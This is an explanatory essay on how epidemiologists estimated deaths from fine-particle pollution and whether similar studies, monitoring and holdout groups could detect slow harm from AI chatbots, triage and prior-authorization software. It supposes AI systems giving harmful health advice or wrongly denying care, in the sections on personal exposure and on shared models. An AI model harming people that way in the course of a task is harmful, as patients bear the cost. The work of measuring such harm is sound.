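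Following thousands of people made the death rates fairly precise, but the study covered only six cities, so any other difference between Steubenville and Portage could have produced the gap. Arden Pope and colleagues addressed this in 1995 with volunteers from an American Cancer Society survey. Among the roughly 295,000 who lived in 50 metropolitan areas with fine-particle measurements, the death rate was 17% higher in the most polluted area than in the least polluted. A longer follow-up, published in 2002, put the rise at about 4% for each extra 10 micrograms per cubic metre.

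These two studies supported expensive limits on fine particles, and industry groups and members of Congress wanted to see the data. The researchers had promised participants confidentiality, so the Health Effects Institute asked an independent team led by Daniel Krewski, a statistician in Ottawa, to check the work from the original records. In 2000, the team reported few errors and nearly the same results, with a gap of 28% instead of 26% for the six cities and 18% instead of 17% for the cancer society data.

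Krewski's team also tested whether dozens of other differences between cities could explain the result. Most made little difference, but including sulfur dioxide, another pollutant from burning coal, weakened the link between fine particles and deaths. The evidence that dirty air shortened lives was therefore stronger than the evidence about which pollutant was responsible. The link was also stronger among people with less education, which may explain part of the gap between the two studies, since the cancer society's volunteers were better educated than average.

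In 2017, Qian Di, Francesca Dominici and colleagues published the largest study, which followed nearly 61 million Medicare members from 2000 to 2012, 22 million of whom died. They estimated pollution in each member's ZIP code from monitors, satellite data and weather models. The death rate was 7.3% higher for each extra 10 micrograms of fine particles per cubic meter of air, with a narrow confidence interval of 7.1% to 7.5%.

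That interval accounts only for chance. Medicare's files don't show who smokes, so the researchers used a survey of a small sample of members and found that smoking and weight were unlikely to explain the result.

| Study | What researchers compared | Rise in deaths per 10 µg/m³ of fine particles |
|---|---|---|
| 600-city time series (2019) | The same city on different days | 0.68% |
| American Cancer Society (2002) | People in different cities | 4% |
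| Medicare (2017) | People in different ZIP codes and years | 7.3% |
| Six Cities (1993) | People in different cities | about 13% |

The Six Cities figure is a conversion, since the study compared cities 18.6 micrograms apart.

### Why the slow effect is larger

Suppose the air in a town were 10 micrograms per cubic meter dirtier every day for a year. By the time-series estimate, there would be 0.68% more deaths each day, and so 0.68% more over the year. By the Medicare estimate, there would be 7.3% more. The gap of more than six percentage points must come from deaths that don't closely follow a bad day, or from differences between places that the Medicare study failed to remove.

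Most epidemiologists accept the first explanation, and it has a plausible mechanism: inhaled particles cause inflammation that speeds up the narrowing of arteries. Pollution also seems to raise the risk of death decades later. Hansell, Ghosh and colleagues (2016), in *Historic air pollution exposure and long-term mortality risks in England and Wales*, matched 367,658 people to the air where they had lived since 1971. For each extra 10 micrograms of black smoke per cubic metre in 1971, the odds of dying three decades later were 2% higher. An effect this small would not show up in daily death counts, and it could come from some lasting difference between smoky and clean districts, such as poverty.

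In a place with 10 extra micrograms of fine particles per cubic meter, the chance that the extra pollution caused any one death is only about 7%, even under the larger Medicare estimate of relative risk, 1.073.

### When pollution changes for an unrelated reason

Nobody can randomly assign people to breathe dirty air for a decade, so economists have looked for policies that happened to do something close to that. In the best-known case, China's government began in the 1950s to give free coal for winter heating to cities north of the Huai River but not to those south of it, because it couldn't afford to heat the whole country. The household registration system made moving difficult, so most people stayed on the side where they were born.

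Chen, Ebenstein, Greenstone and Li reported in 2013 that total particles were about 55% higher just north of the river, and that life expectancy there was 5.5 years lower. They used a regression discontinuity design, which fits one curve to the cities south of the river and another to those north of it, then measures the gap between the curves at the river. The heating rule changes abruptly there, whereas climate and diet change gradually from south to north.

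The size of the jump depends heavily on the curves fitted to the data. Andrew Gelman and Adam Zelizer objected that the researchers had used a flexible cubic curve, which can swing wildly at its ends, where the jump is measured. With straight lines, the gap was about 1.6 years and not statistically significant. In 2017, some of the researchers published a new analysis with more recent deaths, more places and a method that relied mainly on locations close to the river. They found a gap of 3.1 years, nearly all of it from heart and lung disease, with PM10 about 46% higher north of the river. The new estimate agreed with the first in direction but not in size. Even this better estimate describes air several times dirtier than most Americans or Europeans breathe.

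Sudden clean-ups offer another test. Dublin banned the sale of smoky coal in September 1990. Average black smoke levels fell by about 70%, and Luke Clancy and colleagues reported in 2002 that deaths from heart disease and strokes fell by about 10% and deaths from lung disease by about 16%. But heart deaths were falling across Ireland at the time. When a team including one of the original researchers compared Dublin with places without a ban, they found a fall in lung deaths linked to the ban, but no such fall in heart deaths.

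Broader evidence agrees with the cohort studies. Resources for the Future's *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits* cites two studies in which American life expectancy improved as fine particles declined. Most of these studies have a weakness when taken alone, but the case for a causal link rests on how little the weaknesses overlap. Smoking, for example, can't explain a jump in death rates at a Chinese river, and a Chinese heating policy can't explain why more Americans die the day after the air gets worse.

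### From a relative risk to a death toll

An exposure–response function is an estimate of how the risk of death changes with the amount of exposure. Once researchers have one, they can calculate deaths in places where nobody has done a study:

**deaths attributed = total deaths × (1 − 1/RR)**

The term in brackets is another way of writing the probability of causation. RR here is the risk at the measured level of pollution divided by the risk at a chosen reference level.

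In a hypothetical city with 10,000 deaths a year and 15 micrograms of fine particles per cubic meter of air, the estimated number of deaths from the particles depends on the reference level chosen. If the reference is 5 micrograms, the excess is 10, the Medicare function gives a relative risk of 1.073, and the estimate is about 680 deaths a year. If the reference is zero, the estimate is about 1,000.

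Governments publish numbers like these as routine statistics. The European Environment Agency's *Updated data shows over 220,000 premature deaths* attributes 222,000 deaths in the European Union in 2024 to fine particles above 5 micrograms per cubic metre, the World Health Organization's guideline level. The agency's *Premature deaths due to exposure to fine particulate matter in Europe* reports a fall of 57.2% since 2005, which implies about 520,000 deaths that year. The agency calculated this drop of about 300,000 deaths a year by applying the same function to measurements of cleaner air, and nobody observed it directly.

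### Fifty-nine deaths from Volkswagen's software

In September 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) accused Volkswagen of fitting diesel cars with software that detected emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. Within weeks, Barrett, Speth and colleagues (2015) estimated how many Americans the excess emissions would kill in *Impact of the Volkswagen emissions control defeat device on US public health*.

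The researchers first estimated the cars' extra emissions of nitrogen oxides. Engineers at West Virginia University had driven two affected models on real roads, and their measurements implied average emissions of 0.93 grams per kilometer, compared with 0.019 grams in the official test. About 482,000 cars had covered an estimated 40.5 billion kilometers between 2008 and 2015. Multiplying that distance by the difference in emissions per kilometer gives about 37 million kilograms of extra nitrogen oxides.

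The researchers then distributed the gas across a map of the United States according to where diesel cars are driven, in squares about 50 kilometers wide. They used a model of the atmosphere to estimate how much of the gas turned into fine particles and ozone, and how many people breathed them. For fine particles, they estimated an exposure of 0.78 million person-micrograms among people over 30. One person-microgram is one person breathing an extra microgram per cubic meter for a year. Averaged over all Americans over 30, the exposure is roughly 0.004 micrograms per cubic meter for one year.

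The last step used risk functions from the American Cancer Society cohort for heart and lung disease and lung cancer. About 0.6% of Americans over 30 die of these diseases in a year, and an extra microgram raises that risk by about 1%. A rough calculation, 780,000 × 0.006 × 0.01, gives 47 deaths, close to the researchers' 51. Ozone added about eight more, for a total of 59.

The 95% interval is wide, from 10 to 150 deaths, mostly because the estimate depends heavily on two test cars, an atmospheric model and the risk function. A second team, in *Public health impact and economic costs of Volkswagen’s lack of compliance* (2016), estimated 5 to 50 deaths for each year the cars were on the road, which is compatible. Barrett and colleagues also mention that the cheating cars may have used less of the fluid that cleans exhaust, and so leaked less ammonia, which also forms particles. They did not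 calculate how many deaths that might have prevented.

Nobody can identify these 59 people, and some of them were still alive when the paper came out, because the estimate assumed a delay between breathing the particles and dying. An average American fleet driving the same distance would have had about 280 deaths in crashes, each with a police report. Death statistics could not have exposed the software, since 59 deaths over eight years are too few to detect among more than 20 million, but engineers found it by measuring the exhaust.

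Without a recall, the researchers expected the cars to cause another 140 deaths over their remaining lives. Repairing them all by the end of 2016 would prevent about 130 of those deaths. Using the values EPA then placed on a statistical life, they put the full harm at about $2,800 per car and compared that with the maximum fines.

### Low doses and closed data

The Volkswagen estimate includes 51 deaths from fine particles, even though the cars added only a few thousandths of a microgram per cubic meter to the air. That air already held about 8 micrograms on average, so the estimate depends on risk still rising with concentration at that level. It doesn't depend on whether 0.004 micrograms would hurt someone breathing perfectly clean air. If there were a safe threshold at 10 micrograms, most of the 51 deaths would probably drop out of the estimate.

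The evidence for such a threshold is poor. Among people in the Medicare study living below 12 micrograms, the American limit at the time, deaths rose 13.6% for each additional 10 micrograms, a steeper rise than in the full group. According to Resources for the Future, a Washington research institute, expert reviews have consistently supported a straight line with no threshold, and some recent work suggests that the curve is steeper at low levels. EPA has acknowledged more uncertainty below about 8 micrograms. Few people live in air much cleaner than that, and those who do tend to live in remote places that differ from cities in other ways, so the lower end of the curve will probably stay uncertain.

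Critics of the cohort studies also object that outsiders can't check them. Krewski's reanalysis answers much of this objection, but it covered only the early data. In 2017 the epidemiologist James Enstrom, who had obtained an old copy of the cancer society's records, reported that deaths rose by only about 2% per 10 micrograms between 1982 and 1988, just short of statistical significance. Pope, Krewski and others replied that he had used fewer participants, a shorter follow-up and worse pollution data. Both sides have a point, and a true effect of 4% could plausibly have produced Enstrom's result.

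In January 2021, at the end of Donald Trump's first term, the EPA issued a rule that gave less weight to studies whose data were not available for checking. A federal court threw it out within a month. The Medicare studies partly resolve the dispute, because qualified researchers can apply to the government for the same files. But the files will never be public, because they contain millions of people's medical histories.

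### How officials can stop counting

For decades the EPA ran calculations like Barrett's before issuing a rule, and valued the avoided deaths in dollars. When it lowered the annual limit for fine particles from 12 to 9 micrograms per cubic meter in 2024, it said the change would prevent up to 4,500 premature deaths in 2032.

In January 2026 the EPA stopped putting a dollar value on the benefits of reducing fine particles and ozone. In its analysis for a rule on new gas turbines, the agency argued that its past estimates had given the public "a false sense of precision", and said it would not resume until it had more confidence in the models (EPA, 2026). It would still estimate the tons of pollution. The analysis also gives no estimate of deaths, though it still describes long-term exposure to fine particles as linked to premature death, particularly in people with heart or lung disease. The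 agency told Good Morning America that it would continue to consider lives saved when setting limits.

Some of EPA's criticism is reasonable, because for smaller rules it had often used a national average benefit per ton of pollution, although a ton released upwind of Chicago does more harm than one released in rural Nevada. Resources for the Future replies that EPA had published ranges and sensitivity tests for years, and that its estimates of industry's costs are uncertain too. The new analysis still reports those costs to three significant figures, with net savings of $33.8 million to $87.0 million. A wide range of benefits would have been better than leaving them blank, because a comparison of costs and benefits treats a missing value as zero.

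For the turbine rule, the omission hardly matters. Summed over eight years, EPA's yearly figures range from a 765-ton cut in nitrogen oxide emissions to a 220-ton increase. At the Volkswagen study's rate of about one death per 620 metric tons, the rule would prevent at most about one death or cause at most about a third of a death. This estimate is very rough because turbines and cars pollute different places, but no plausible correction would make it large. The same omission for a rule on the scale of the 2024 limit would leave out thousands of deaths.

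That limit is still in force. In June 2026 a federal appeals court unanimously refused EPA's request to strike it down (Daly, 2026, *Appeals court rejects Trump EPA bid to abandon rule restricting deadly soot*). A petition for Supreme Court review of the ruling is on the Kentucky Attorney General's website.

Researchers outside EPA can also make the estimates that the agency has stopped making. In November 2026, Resources for the Future's *Losing the Endangerment Finding* estimated the forgone air-quality benefits of repealing federal standards for cars and power plants at about $780 billion. Such estimates depend on published emissions data and on risk functions from earlier cohort studies, so they will remain possible as long as someone keeps collecting the data for both.

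## Can the same methods be used for AI?

In an April 2026 article, Parikh and colleagues argue that epidemiologists can study AI with many of the methods they use for air pollution. They start from air researchers' distinction between ambient exposure, which is the pollution in the air a neighborhood shares, and personal exposure, which is what one resident breathes in. For AI, ambient exposure comes from institutions, through systems such as a hospital's triage software, an insurer's claims system or a lender's credit model. Personal exposure is a person's own use, such as asking a chatbot about a rash.

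Ambient and personal exposure need different studies. Researchers can study ambient exposure by comparing places or institutions, without knowing what each person did. To study personal exposure, they have to follow individuals and record what they use. Parikh and colleagues admit that some cases fall between the two, such as when a woman chooses to scroll through health videos that an algorithm selected for her.

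AmeriSpeak, a nationally representative survey of 1,163 American adults, gives an indication of personal exposure to AI. In it, 57% of respondents used generative AI for at least one personal purpose, and 17% used AI for health, including symptom checkers and fitness apps. The health figure was 30% among Black adults, 16% among white adults and 9% among Hispanic adults. These subgroups are small, but if the pattern is real, Black Americans would be the first to feel any effect on health, good or bad.

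Parikh and colleagues found no nationally representative American survey that links AI use to health outcomes. NCHS, the federal health statistics agency, lists some relevant questions for a round of its Rapid Surveys, including whether people used a chatbot while having suicidal thoughts and whether a chatbot ever gave them advice that felt harmful. The answers would help with studying some illnesses, but to study deaths, researchers would have to match respondents with death records and wait. About 60 of 5,500 adults polled would die within a year, while detecting a 10% rise in deaths takes about 1,570 deaths in the unexposed group alone.

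### Measuring the exposure

An air monitor records particles whether or not anyone nearby has noticed them, but AI use is usually measured by polls. In August 2024, 33% of American adults told the Pew Research Center (2026) that they had ever used a chatbot, and in June 2026, 51% said that they ever use one. The two figures are not directly comparable, because someone who tried ChatGPT once in 2023 and gave up would answer yes to the first question and probably no to the second. Neither question distinguishes a student who wants help with an essay from a man who asks every week about his heart pills.

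People also misjudge how much they use digital services, and these errors shrink the apparent effect. Suppose AI use raises the risk of death by 5%, half the population uses it, and a survey puts a random 20% of users and 20% of non-users in the wrong group. The measured increase would be about 3%, and a study would need nearly three times as many people to detect it. Surveys are close to useless for measuring ambient exposure, because patients seldom know whether software scored them.

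Pollution researchers also had a stable unit. Particles differ chemically from place to place, but a microgram per cubic meter meant the same concentration in 1975 as it does now. A year of using "ChatGPT Health" has no fixed meaning. When OpenAI launched the feature in January 2026, it kept health chats in a separate space. By the autumn, according to OpenAI's *Health in ChatGPT*, a new version let ChatGPT draw on a user's connected medical records in any conversation, and the default permissions for new connections had changed in September. The underlying models changed too. A study that followed people for ten years, as the pollution cohort studies did, would describe products that were no longer available.

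Early cholesterol blood tests contained too much error for valid comparisons across populations until a federal program established a common reference method in more than 500 laboratories, according to Tempest-Walters (2025) in *Toward AI epidemiology*. The paper proposes a standard measure for AI as well. A second language model would read each exchange between a professional and an AI system and score how well the advice fits the relevant policy and how well evidence supports it. In a small first test, the scoring model gave the same scores in two runs.

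Repeatable scores could still be wrong. A laboratory can check its cholesterol test against a reference sample, but Tempest-Walters concedes that the instrument here is the same kind of system as the thing it measures. The scheme also requires a human reviewer who can overrule the AI, so it could cover a loan officer but not a person alone at home with a chatbot.

AI can also affect how the outcome is measured. Parikh and colleagues point out that in places where many people die outside the health system, algorithms already assign causes of death for official estimates. If such an algorithm changed, recorded heart deaths could jump even if the actual number stayed the same. Counting deaths from all causes avoids this problem.

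### Finding people to compare

The Six Cities study could link air pollution to deaths because the air in Steubenville was much dirtier than the air in Portage. With AI systems, there may be no less exposed group like Portage. Suppose the company that supplies triage software to most American hospitals updates it at all of them overnight in November. Deaths will probably be higher in December than in October, but they usually are, and no hospitals will still be running the old version for comparison.

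Institutions that share a model make the same mistakes. If ten insurers license the same review software, and it underestimates how much rehabilitation stroke patients need, patients do equally badly at all ten, and comparing the insurers would not reveal the problem. Ten separate teams of reviewers would make different mistakes, and the worst team might stand out. The research on Medicare Advantage plan closures could detect differences in mortality only because the plans differed.

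Chatbots have plenty of non-users, but they are a poor comparison group because their risk of dying differs from users' for other reasons. HealthDay's *One in Four Use AI for Health Information* (2026) describes a Gallup survey of more than 5,500 adults. Among those who had used AI for health information in the past 30 days, 27% said they did not want to pay for a doctor's visit and 14% said they could not. People who can't afford a doctor are at higher risk of dying whatever a chatbot tells them. Seriously ill people also have more to ask about. Suppose 2% of users and 1% of non-users have an illness that kills a fifth of its patients within a year, and everyone else has a yearly risk of 0.8%. Users would then die at a rate 19% higher than non-users even if the chatbot had no effect. That difference is far larger than the 0.6% increase in risk from the hypothetical assistant that caused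 500 deaths.

Education biases the comparison in the opposite direction. In the AmeriSpeak survey, about 20% of college-educated adults used AI daily, compared with 8% of other adults, and people with more education live longer. Researchers can adjust for education and for known illnesses, but if someone asks a chatbot about a new symptom on Monday and goes to the hospital on Thursday, the symptom may not be in any record when they use the chatbot.

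Some non-users are also exposed. If a daughter asks ChatGPT about her father's pills, a survey would count him as unexposed. Parikh and colleagues note that this breaks a standard assumption of causal studies, that one person's treatment does not affect another's outcome. A second assumption, that everyone in the treated group gets the same treatment, fails because a chatbot adapts its answers to each user.

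The companies' logs would solve part of the measurement problem, since they record what people asked and which model answered. But Parikh and colleagues compare relying on logs to studying the effects of smoking with data from cigarette buyers alone. The logs are also private, for good reasons as well as commercial ones, whereas pollution researchers have independent access to data because governments require reporting. Parikh and colleagues want laws that make AI companies share data under privacy protections, and registries of AI exposure like those that track drug safety.

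### Where the analogy stops

Breathing soot improves nobody's health, so an average effect of pollution hides little except differences in how badly it hurts people. AI advice, however, can help one patient and harm another. Parikh and colleagues say the dose–response relationship may even change direction, with benefits at moderate use and harm at the extremes. The straight-line exposure–response function that worked well in pollution research would then be wrong at both levels of use. If people who ask a chatbot a few questions a year live slightly longer and people who consult it all day die slightly sooner, a straight line fitted to all of them could be flat.

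They also acknowledge that comparing AI with pollution risks treating AI use as a disease, and that direct evidence is still scarce for some of the roles they propose for AI, such as income affecting health through AI because richer people can pay for better tools. They concentrate on generative AI, although the argument would extend to older scoring systems and recommendation feeds. Those older systems may matter more for deaths, because an insurer's software can withhold a treatment while a chatbot can only discourage it.

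Researchers may still be able to use the approach that gave pollution research some of its best evidence, which was to find a change in exposure that had nothing to do with people's health. Parikh and colleagues expect policy changes and new safety filters to create such natural experiments for AI.

### Launches, outages and updates

A product that launches in some countries and not in others is an obvious candidate for these methods. In January 2026, OpenAI offered ChatGPT Health to a small group of early users but excluded the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom (*Introducing ChatGPT Health*). The reason was local regulation, according to Axios' *OpenAI's ChatGPT Health tools spark safety debate* (2026). This helps the comparison because a privacy rule is unlikely to have much to do with where a country's death rate was already heading. On July 23 the feature opened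 to all adult users in the United States but stayed blocked in Europe, as Notebookcheck reported.

A comparison of American and European death rates would still reveal very little. Europeans could keep asking ordinary ChatGPT about their health, and even among people with the dedicated feature, most health conversations take place outside it. The launch therefore changed exposure much less than the headlines suggested. The United States and Europe also have different flu seasons, heat waves and hospitals. For the same reasons, the comparison would fail to show any lives the feature saved.

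Differences inside the United States may be more useful. Users can connect their medical records only if their hospital system supports it, so researchers could compare patients whose hospitals added support early with those whose hospitals did so late. This works only if the order depended on technical matters. If the richest hospitals went first, the comparison would mostly measure the effects of wealth.

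Outages could help researchers measure deaths caused by an AI system because they are sudden and unrelated to anyone's health, but small effects would be hard to detect. An outage stops the system's advice for a few hours, much as wind clears smoke from a city. About 2,120 Americans die in an average six-hour period, and that number typically varies by 46 through chance. The hypothetical assistant's 500 deaths a year come to about a third of a death in six hours. Even with a perfect forecast of normal deaths, researchers would need about 140,000 six-hour outages to detect that effect reliably. If the assistant caused 25,000 deaths a year, they would need about 57.

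Many users would also switch to a rival chatbot during an outage, and an outage can reveal only harm that follows within hours. Counting emergency visits or nurse hotline calls during outages would be more practical than counting deaths, because they are more numerous and respond faster.

Updates happen more often than outages, and their effects last. But an update usually changes every user's exposure on nearly the same day, which again leaves no comparison group.

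### WISeR's six states

WISeR, Medicare's pilot of AI-assisted prior authorization, avoids several of these problems. Exposure depends mainly on where a patient is treated, Medicare already has the claims and dates of death, and no AI company has to share its logs. CMS's *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions* gives "comparison feasibility" as one reason for the choice of states. KFF's *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare's New WISeR Model* (2026) adds that CMS considered how easily it could compare each state with others whose claims the same regional contractor handles.

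Medicare has done this kind of study before. In *Evaluation of the Medicare Prior Authorization Model*, Asher, Contreary and colleagues (2021) examined a requirement that regular non-emergency ambulance rides be approved in advance. They followed people with kidney failure or severe pressure ulcers from 2012 to 2019 in eight pilot states and Washington, DC, and in 13 comparison states. They weighted the comparison group to resemble the pilot group and checked that deaths and hospital use had moved in parallel before the pilot began. Use of the rides fell by 72%. The chance of dying in a given quarter had been 5.5%, and the estimated change was almost exactly zero.

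That is only partly reassuring, because the study could have missed a rise in deaths among the people who lost rides. The analysis had 13.2 million observations, each covering one person for one quarter. If they were spread evenly between the two groups of states and the periods before and after, the study could reliably detect a change of about 0.07 percentage points in the quarterly death rate. Fewer than one in ten of these people used the rides in any quarter, so at most about 7% lost them. Their quarterly risk of death would have had to rise from 5.5% to 6.5% for the study to reliably detect the change. The true threshold is probably higher, because state death rates also change for unrelated reasons.

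A WISeR study could use the same design. It would include people in traditional Medicare who, before the pilot, had a condition that doctors treat with the listed services, such as narrowing of the spinal canal. Choosing people who got an injection in 2026 would be a mistake, because the pilot affects who gets one. The researchers would measure how deaths changed between the year before January 15, 2026, when review of new procedures began, and the year after, and compare that with the change in states outside the pilot.

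According to KFF, 207,500 people in the six states received at least one of the listed services in 2024, and about 850,000 did elsewhere. In the best case, the diagnoses would pick out exactly these two groups. If 4% of each group died each year, a round figure for people of Medicare age, there would be about 8,300 deaths in the six states, and the study could reliably detect a change of about 390, or just under 5%. If the study included all 6.4 million people with traditional Medicare in those states, the smallest change it could reliably detect would rise to about 2,200 deaths.

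Most patients still get their procedure, which dilutes any effect on deaths. In Texas, 62% of requests won approval at first and 84% after human review, according to a *Washington Post* analysis cited in an EFF lawsuit and quoted by AASM, an association of sleep doctors. If the other 16% went without, their yearly risk of death would have to rise from 4% to about 5.2% for the study to detect a change. Nobody expects missing a steroid injection to raise the risk that much, and CMS excluded services whose delay would be dangerous. A study of the first year will almost certainly find no significant change in deaths, even if the pilot caused or prevented a hundred. Comparing six years of data with the six years before the pilot would lower the smallest detectable change in deaths to about 2%, if Congress lets the pilot run that long.

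Other changes complicate the comparison. On the day WISeR began, Medicare cut its payment for skin substitutes nationwide, from an average of $1,470 per square centimeter in 2024 to about $127 for most uses. The cut affected some states more than others, since Medicare had spent $674 per member on these products in Oklahoma and $143 in Ohio. Leaving out patients with chronic wounds would mostly solve this problem. Ohio's contractor also planned to approve every request at first, so early deaths there are weak evidence about the effects of denials. CMS plans to exempt doctors whose requests are usually approved, which would leave a shrinking and unusual group under review.

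A clear result would also be hard to attribute to AI. The comparison is between AI-assisted review and almost no review, so it would measure the effect of prior authorization as a whole. To isolate the software's effect, Medicare would need some states where people alone did the same reviews.

For those reasons, other outcomes deserve more attention in the first years than deaths do. Opioid prescriptions, falls and hospital stays are more common than deaths, and each could increase or decrease.

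### A study of one question and one update

Parikh and colleagues outline a study of teenagers aged 13 to 17 with no history of depression. Researchers would record their chatbot use for a year, through questionnaires and phone logs, and count new cases of depression. The design's weakness, as Parikh and colleagues acknowledge, is that teenagers prone to depression may be more likely to use chatbots.

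A model update can get around this weakness if researchers can see users' questions. People who ask a chatbot whether to stop their blood thinner are unlike people who don't ask, but those who asked in May should be much like those who asked in July. If the company changed the model in June, the two groups got different advice for a reason unrelated to them. No published study seems to have used this approach.

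The study would include Medicare members aged 65 or over who asked the chatbot about stopping a blood thinner in the three months before or after the update, and who had filled a prescription for it in the 90 days before asking. An ethics board would have to approve a confidential match between chat logs and Medicare files. Asking for consent afterward would not work, because the people who had died could not give it.

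The exposure would be the version of the AI that answered each person's first question on the subject. The researchers would also put a sample of the questions to both versions and have doctors grade the answers without knowing which version wrote them. If both versions gave the same advice, the study could stop there.

The researchers would compare people who asked the chatbot about their medicines before the update with people who asked after it. To remove the effects of season and of new drugs, they would also track patients on the same medicines who used the chatbot only for unrelated things, such as recipes, before and after the same date.

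Follow-up lasts 180 days from each person's first question. Everyone stays in the group of the version that first answered them, even if they ask again later, because the people who ask again may be the ones who are getting worse.

The primary outcome is death from any cause, and the secondary outcomes are strokes, serious bleeding and missed refills. Blood thinners prevent strokes but cause bleeding, so stopping one could save some patients, and the study has to be able to detect that too.

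As an invented example, suppose that 20% of people who asked the old version stopped their medicine, compared with 15% of people who asked the new one, and that stopping raises the risk of death over 180 days from 2.5% to 4.5%. The update would lower the average risk by 0.1 percentage points. Detecting this drop would take about 765,000 people in each of the four groups, probably far more than ask any chatbot this question in three months. Detecting the fall in missed refills would take only about 2,000 per group.

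So the practical study would measure how the chatbot changes what people do and get the risk of stopping the drug from medical trials. Multiplying the two gives an estimate of the deaths, much as Barrett's team multiplied Volkswagen's extra pollution by a risk measured in earlier cohorts. With these numbers, the update would prevent one death for every 1,000 people who asked. The main weakness is that people in drug trials may differ from people who stop because of a chatbot, some of whom may have had good reason to stop. Comparing the strokes and bleeds in the linked records with the number expected from the trials would give at least a rough check.

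## What monitoring would catch slow harm?

A monitoring system sets up the comparison in advance, whereas a study of a past update depends on a company having changed its model at a convenient moment. The best evidence that such a comparison can detect the effect of a very small nudge comes from letters about a tax penalty.

### The letters from the tax office

Around the end of 2016, the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) wrote to 3.9 million households that had paid a fine for going without health insurance, explaining the fine and how to enroll in a plan. The budget did not cover everyone, so a randomly chosen 14% of the sample got no letter. *Does Having Health Insurance Coverage Reduce Mortality?*, a summary by the research foundation NIHCM, reports that the letters made uninsured people 1.1 percentage points more likely to enroll over the next two years.

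Three Treasury economists, Jacob Goldin, Ithai Lurie and Janet McCubbin, then looked at deaths. They found one fewer death for every 1,648 people aged 45 to 64 on the mailing list, which the *New York Times* reporter Sarah Kliff summed up as 700 lives saved. The published version of the study gives one fewer death for every 1,587.

Nobody can name any of the 700 people whose deaths the letters prevented. The effect could be detected because the control group showed how many deaths to expect without the letters. The figures imply about 1.15 million recipients aged 45 to 64 and about 190,000 people of that age in the control group. If 1% of them would normally die within two years (a round figure), the control group had about 1,900 deaths, and letters would have prevented about 115 of those. Chance typically moves a count of 1,900 by about 43. Without a control group, an analyst would have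 had to predict the recipients' deaths to within a few percent. Comparing people who enrolled with people who didn't would mostly have measured who was already ill.

The records mattered as much as the random choice. The tax files identified every person, insurers had reported each person's months of coverage, and the Social Security death file showed who had died. The study therefore needed no survey, and nobody could drop out.

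In *The accidental experiment that saved 700 lives*, the statistician Andrew Gelman called the letter study an inspiring story of what a natural experiment can teach. He wanted a multilevel model, which steadies noisy estimates for separate groups by letting them borrow information from each other. But he thought the economists were right to publish first and leave that to others. One of his readers objected that poor people are less likely to receive or open a letter. Another replied that random assignment solves this because the study measures the effect of sending a letter, including to people who throw it away. A study that offered an AI tool to a random group would likewise measure the effect of the offer, including on people who never used the tool.

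Kaestner (2021), in *Mortality and Science*, was much harsher. He argued that the study was far too small to detect a plausible effect, and that its estimate was large enough to fit the absurd conclusion that insurance abolishes death. The arithmetic supports him. If the letters helped only the extra 1.1% who enrolled, those people's risk of dying within two years would have had to fall by about 5.5 percentage points, but it was only about 1% to begin with. Some of the benefit could have gone to people who would have enrolled anyway but did so sooner, which would reduce the problem but not remove it.

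In *Response to “Mortality and Science”* (2021), Goldin, Lurie and McCubbin replied that Kaestner had found no error in their analysis and offered no new data. Their case rests on the random assignment and on a confidence interval that excludes zero. Even the end of the interval nearest zero would mean that each month of coverage cut the death rate of those who enrolled by about 2.4%.

The letters probably saved lives, but probably far fewer than 700. On the round figures above, the smallest effect the study could reliably detect was about 0.07 percentage points, slightly more than the 0.06 it found, and studies that find effects too small to detect reliably tend to overestimate them. Even so, no other study has come as close to detecting the deaths that a single small message prevents.

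An AI company or a hospital could copy the design. It would need a record of which decisions the AI changed, a way to find out who died, a comparison group, and a rule for deciding when a difference is large enough to act on.

### Recording what the AI changed

Most systems can log their output, but the log rarely shows what would have happened without that output. For example, a triage record that reads "low priority, nurse agreed" doesn't show whether the nurse would have chosen low priority on her own.

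A hospital can measure how the software changes nurses' rankings by hiding its score for a random 5% of patients. Suppose nurses rank 30% of those patients as low priority, and 34% of the patients whose score they can see. The software has then moved a net four patients in 100 down the queue. But the net figure would be the same if it had moved six down and two up. To see both movements, the hospital could ask nurses to record their own ranking for a sample of patients before the score appears. That takes time, and nurses may be slower to change a ranking they have already recorded, so the hospital can use each method to check the other.

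Sebin and Karaman Sebin propose that every report of an AI incident include the software version, the input, the output and its stated uncertainty, what the user did next, the patient's subgroup and, where possible, how many times people had used the system. They also want hospitals to decide in advance when to act. For example, a hospital would adjust the threshold if referrals exceeded the clinic's capacity, and return to the old version if harm per use exceeded a set limit. They concede that nobody has tested the scheme and that there is little evidence so far that this kind of governance reduces harm to patients.

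A chatbot company can record the question, the answer and the model version, but it can't see what the user then decides. For most purposes it doesn't need to know the decision if it has a comparison group and the right records of what happened afterward.

### Finding out who died

In the United States, researchers' main source of death data is the National Death Index, which the National Center for Health Statistics compiles from state death records going back to 1979. Researchers submit names, dates of birth and, if they have them, Social Security numbers, and receive a list of likely matches. They must apply for approval and pay fees, and they may use the matches only for health research. The complete file for each year usually appears about a year after that year ends, although an early version comes out sooner. Medicare learns of its members' deaths much faster, so older Americans are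 the easiest group to monitor.

Denmark has had a personal identity number for every resident since 1968, and hospitals, pharmacies and tax offices all use it. The population register normally records a death within days. Researchers can use the number to link a prescription to a death without guessing whether the two records belong to the same person. They must work through an approved Danish institution, on secure servers, with the identities removed.

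Britain falls somewhere between the two. Families in England normally have to register a death within five days, but a death that goes to an inquest may not reach the register for months. Digital Health's *Data Improvements Essential to Make GP Monitoring Work* (2003) reports that researchers at Imperial College London matched seven years of registered deaths to the patient lists of general practitioners (GPs), or family doctors. They concluded that monitoring death rates among GPs' patients could work, but only if the data improved.

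A more basic problem with chatbots is that their users are hard to match to death records. A hospital knows its patients' names and birth dates, but many people open a chatbot account with little more than an email address. Users who have connected their medical records would be much easier to match, but they are probably not typical of the rest.

### Holding some people back

A holdout group is a randomly chosen share of people who do not get a company's new system for a time. When a chatbot company releases a new model, the holdout group can still use the old one. Comparing the two groups then shows whether the change made people safer.

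Small holdout groups are easier to accept but reduce statistical power. A study with 14% of its people in the control group, like the IRS experiment, needs about twice as many people in total as one with an even split. Among the 10 million users of the hypothetical assistant, a 14% holdout would reliably detect a change of about 2,400 deaths a year, but not the 500 that the assistant causes.

The solution is to randomize only the people exposed to the risk. The company could assign each of the 500,000 people who ask about stopping a medicine to one of the two versions when they first ask. Because the question comes before the answer, the answer can't influence who is in the study. An even split would give about a 70% chance of detecting the assistant's harm after a year, compared with about 40% for a 14% holdout. A second year, or a second company with a similar product, would raise the even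 split's chance above the usual 80% target.

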